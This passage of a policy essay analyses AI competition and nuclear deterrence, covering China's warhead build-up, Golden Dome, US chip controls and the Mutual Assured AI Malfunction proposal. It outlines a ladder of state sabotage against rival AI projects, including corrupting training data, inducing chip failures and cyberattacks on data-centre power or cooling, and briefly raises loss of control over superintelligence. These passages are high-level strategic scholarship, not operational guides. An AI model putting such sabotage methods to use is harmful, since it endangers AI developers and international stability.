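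| Technology denial | Limited to what could expose or block nuclear forces | Broad, because general progress in AI may threaten those forces | Broad, to slow the rival's economy and reduce its influence |
| Arms control | Fairly easy, because neither side needs superiority | Hard, because each side hopes to escape stalemate or fears that the other will | Possible, as a way to limit what the rival does best |
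| Attacks on a rival's AI projects | Very few, because an AI lead is not worth the risk of nuclear war | Tempting for a state that expects to lose its deterrent | Quiet sabotage, but nothing likely to start a war |

Nuclear revolution theorists' predictions assume that governments understand their own position. Jervis admitted that American leaders often had not, so conduct that contradicts these predictions may mean either that the theory is wrong or that governments misunderstand their position.

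### Warheads and missile defence

China is quickly enlarging its nuclear arsenal. It publishes no warhead figures, but the US Department of Defense estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, researchers studying satellite images found that China was building about 300 missile silos in its northern deserts. An attacker that fired two warheads at each silo would need 600, nearly two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

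Revolution theorists can explain China's nuclear build-up as an effort to make retaliation certain. They would find it harder to explain if China kept adding warheads after its forces were safe, but no outsider knows how many its leaders think they need. AI probably wasn't the original reason for the build-up, because China began building the silos before the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to it in 2022.

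New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control but has failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. He says all three countries are trying to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence by deploying more strategic weapons and fielding "more usable" ones for regional wars. Kimball's organisation, the Arms Control Association, campaigns for nuclear limits, so he is not a neutral judge of the administration's diplomacy.

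If numbers mattered as little as Jervis thought, Washington and Moscow should have found it easy to replace a limit that had been in force for fifteen years. They failed to replace it, which fits the critics' predictions better. But a limit can end without a build-up following. Both countries can put more warheads on missiles they already have, and whether they do will be better evidence of how much they value superiority.

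The United States also wants a much larger missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for the system now called Golden Dome, which is meant to protect the country against Russia and China as well as weaker enemies. Earlier administrations designed their defences against long-range missiles mainly to counter North Korea and Iran. In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, a twentieth of what Winter-Levy suggested the country might spend on a system that could perhaps stop only North Korea's missiles.

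Golden Dome contradicts the revolution theorists' advice more plainly than any other American policy. They would answer that it will fail because rivals will find ways around it. Fearon thinks American missile defences and Washington's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped lead Russia to develop the Poseidon torpedo. A critic like Green could count Poseidon as an American success if it cost Russia more than the defences cost the United States.

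Some responses would make an arsenal harder to disarm but more likely to be launched by accident. Rehman suggests in his Modern War Institute essay that states worried about Golden Dome may automate part of their retaliation. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

### Chip controls and the AI dialogue

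US restrictions on selling AI chips to China, tightened in 2023, fit the predictions of both groups of critics because they cover far more chips than China would need to find submarines or intercept missiles. But a revolution theorist could also defend them. The same chips can train a chatbot or a program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images, and a government has no practical way to block only the military use by restricting chip sales.

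The United States has also relaxed its controls on chip exports. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that believed AI would soon determine who could survive a nuclear war would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is an argument about influence and markets more than survival.

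In September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Kimball had urged them to use the summit to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Both governments had already promised more than once to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but Kimball points out that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on how to define or enforce that principle.

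Each view can explain the dialogue. Revolution theorists would expect two vulnerable states to look for ways to avoid an accidental war. Green would expect each to look for limits that hurt the other more, as Washington did in the SALT talks. Agreeing to talk commits neither side to anything, so the dialogue will help decide between the views only if one side accepts a limit on something it does well.

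### Why the record does not settle the matter

Much of the AI race is between companies. American developers would compete for customers and investors even if China had no AI industry, and a government might help them because it wants growth. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Commercial motives also explain the sale of H200 chips better than fear does.

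Governments might also be racing because they misunderstand what they could win. An article in Lawfare argues that policymakers wrongly expect whichever country builds a powerful AI system to gain enormous and lasting influence. Weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy. If that is right, no country can win the race for good, and a temporary lead brings little reward.

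Whether people think an AI race can be won seems to affect the policies they recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond if AGI is developed. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Exercises are weaker evidence than real decisions, but these show how the same news can lead to different policies.

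A mathematical model from RAND similarly treats the choice to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. This makes conduct hard to interpret, as a simple example shows. Suppose racing lowers a state's payoff by 2 units, mainly because it makes accidents more likely. If both states race or both hold back, each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it leads for certain. A state that thinks leading is worth over 4 units more than trailing then expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does.

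A government should hold back if it expects a lead to bring only extra wealth and influence, worth 3, but race if it expects to gain the power to disarm its rival, worth 20. If both governments expect to gain that power, both will race and each will end up 2 worse off than if both had held back. An observer who sees them racing can infer that each values the lead at more than 4, but not whether either valuation is correct. The inference fails if private companies are racing for their own reasons.

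Historians needed declassified records to show that domestic pressure was probably not the main cause of American nuclear competition in the 1970s, and comparable records about AI will remain secret for years. Until then, what governments do about their own nuclear forces may be the best guide to their motives. If a trailing state makes its submarines and launchers harder to destroy and then worries less about its rival's AI, that would support the revolution theorists. If it protects its forces and still spends heavily to catch up in AI, it probably wants something besides survival.

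### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival might lose control of such a system or use it against everyone else. Other states could not be sure of surviving either outcome, so they would disable the project before it was finished.

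"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly violent ways a state could disrupt a rival's AI project. The state could begin by spying on the developer's messages and staff. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which might look like bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. At the top of the ladder, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

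Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any government could protect a large AI project from attack. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. States that understand this should give up trying to win outright, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to that position.

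Governments would still have to keep the arrangement stable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reach similar understandings not to fortify AI projects. They recommend building data centres far from cities, stating clearly which acts would provoke which responses, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

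Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower its rivals in other ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it disable those deterrents too. A nuclear-armed state could lose influence and some disputes abroad if a rival gained subnuclear dominance, but only a rival's strategic monopoly would expose it to conquest. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to reject any large disadvantage in AI, which implies that either outcome is worth a dangerous confrontation to prevent. The nuclear revolution argument implies that only a strategic monopoly would justify that risk.

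They cite as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Washington did not attack, even though China could not then have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A state that bombed American data centres today would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Objections to relying on sabotage

RAND researchers Michael Mazarr, Rehman and Karl Mueller were among the first to criticise MAIM, warning in March 2025 that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has since restated their objections and proposed an alternative.

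He argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and there is no obvious threshold between acceptable and dangerous AI. A threat to attack might also encourage states to rush, because if superintelligence could protect its owner from attack, a state that built it before its rival acted would be safe.

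Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Secure retaliation removed the reason to strike first, but under MAIM each side must be ready to strike first, in response to a research project that might look harmless to the people running it.

His objection about the number of targets applies mainly to bombing, since a saboteur who corrupts one training run does not need to reach hundreds of sites. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but a developer that mistakes secret sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and carry on. To deter the developer, the saboteur would have to reveal something about what it had done, which would invite retaliation and help the developer keep the saboteur out next time.

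*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published by AI Frontiers, rejects the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive. It argues that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and that its rival is only trying to preserve a balance of power. It adds that military cyber commands already prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect espionage and preparations for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the preparations will persuade anyone to stop seeking dominance.

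In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM would require China to believe American domination would be bad enough to justify threatening attacks, and he thinks it probably does. The United States would also have to prefer an agreed slowdown to a war with China. In that case, the threat could lead to a negotiated settlement. But if Washington thought China was bluffing, it would not slow down.

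Formal analysis gives some support to both views. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game in which cooperation produces the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs, which the danger of nuclear escalation could change greatly.

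Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spread out, hide and harden its facilities so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

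These proposals contradict MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining exposed. Which approach is safer depends partly on whether the trailing state's nuclear forces are secure. If they are, protecting the leader's data centres removes an easy target without endangering the trailing state's survival. Otherwise, fortifications could convince the trailing state that it must attack before they are complete.

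### When a trailing state would have reason to attack

A nuclear-armed state that trusts its arsenal has much less to fear from the commitment problem, because even a much stronger rival could not safely conquer it later. Fearon applies this argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AGI is unlikely to end vulnerability to nuclear attack, and that reaching it first would therefore not bring a military advantage that could justify panic or a preventive attack. He expects even a state without AGI to find ways to keep its deterrent, and passes on a suggestion that Russia could hide missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

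Whether a trailing state would find it worthwhile to attack the leader's AI project depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Suppose, as in the earlier crisis example, that it values its regime at 10 and would lose 50 in a nuclear war. It believes that if it does nothing, there is a probability q that the leader will become able to disarm it and overthrow the regime. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of success times 10q is greater than the added risk of nuclear war times 50.

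| Method | Chance of stopping the leader | Added risk of nuclear war | Worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Open cyberattack | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 90 per cent | 20 per cent | Never worthwhile |

If the trailing state is confident that its forces will stay secure, q is close to zero and it has no reason to attack in order to survive. It might still use secret sabotage to protect its influence. Suppose it would certainly lose influence worth 1 if the leader succeeded. Secret sabotage would save 0.5 of that on average, with an expected loss from war of 0.25. An open cyberattack would save the same amount, but with an expected loss from war of 2.5. Under the nuclear revolution argument, a trailing state therefore has good reason to avoid open attacks, but not necessarily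 secret sabotage.

If the trailing state puts q at 60 per cent, an open cyberattack becomes worthwhile, but by only 0.5. It would usually do better to protect its own arsenal. If quieter submarines and better decoys cut q from 60 to 10 per cent, they would save 5 on average without attacking the leader. A trailing state has a strong reason to attack early only if it expects to lose its deterrent whatever it does to protect it. Its present security matters less, because a state whose forces are safe today may still attack if it expects them to be exposed in five years and sees no way to prevent it.

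The leading state's actual abilities matter only through what the trailing state believes about them. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to stability than how close anyone really is to building it. Brundage warns that a state could feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. For a trailing state, faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave it less time to repair its forces if it guessed wrong.

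China does not seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow closely behind and copy American advances, which would give it more reason to spy on American AI projects than to sabotage them. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Neither the United States nor China has admitted sabotaging the other's AI projects, though successful secret sabotage would leave little public evidence.

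Revolution theorists would expect this restraint, but it only weakly supports their view. Chinese leaders may feel safe because they trust their nuclear forces, or because they do not believe that superintelligence is near. Their behaviour would be the same in either case unless they came to expect superintelligence soon, so it does not yet show whether they trust their arsenal enough to tolerate falling behind.

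The state that is ahead in an AI race may be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely overall, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. According to the newsletter Import AI, later RAND work found that the risk is highest when leaders expect that being first will bring a decisive and lasting advantage.

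A trailing state's secure arsenal makes such an attack less attractive because it limits what the leader could do with a monopoly and makes large-scale bombing of the trailing state's data centres extremely dangerous. Karl Mueller cautions that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Threatening the AI industry of a state that is losing the race may also do little to deter it, because it would gladly give up a weaker project to destroy a stronger one.

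The leading state's choice of other weapons can also affect whether its rival expects to be able to retaliate. An American lead in AI gives Beijing and Moscow one reason to doubt that they will always be able to, and Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, gives them another. Even if it never works, Chinese and Russian leaders have to decide how to respond years before they can know that.
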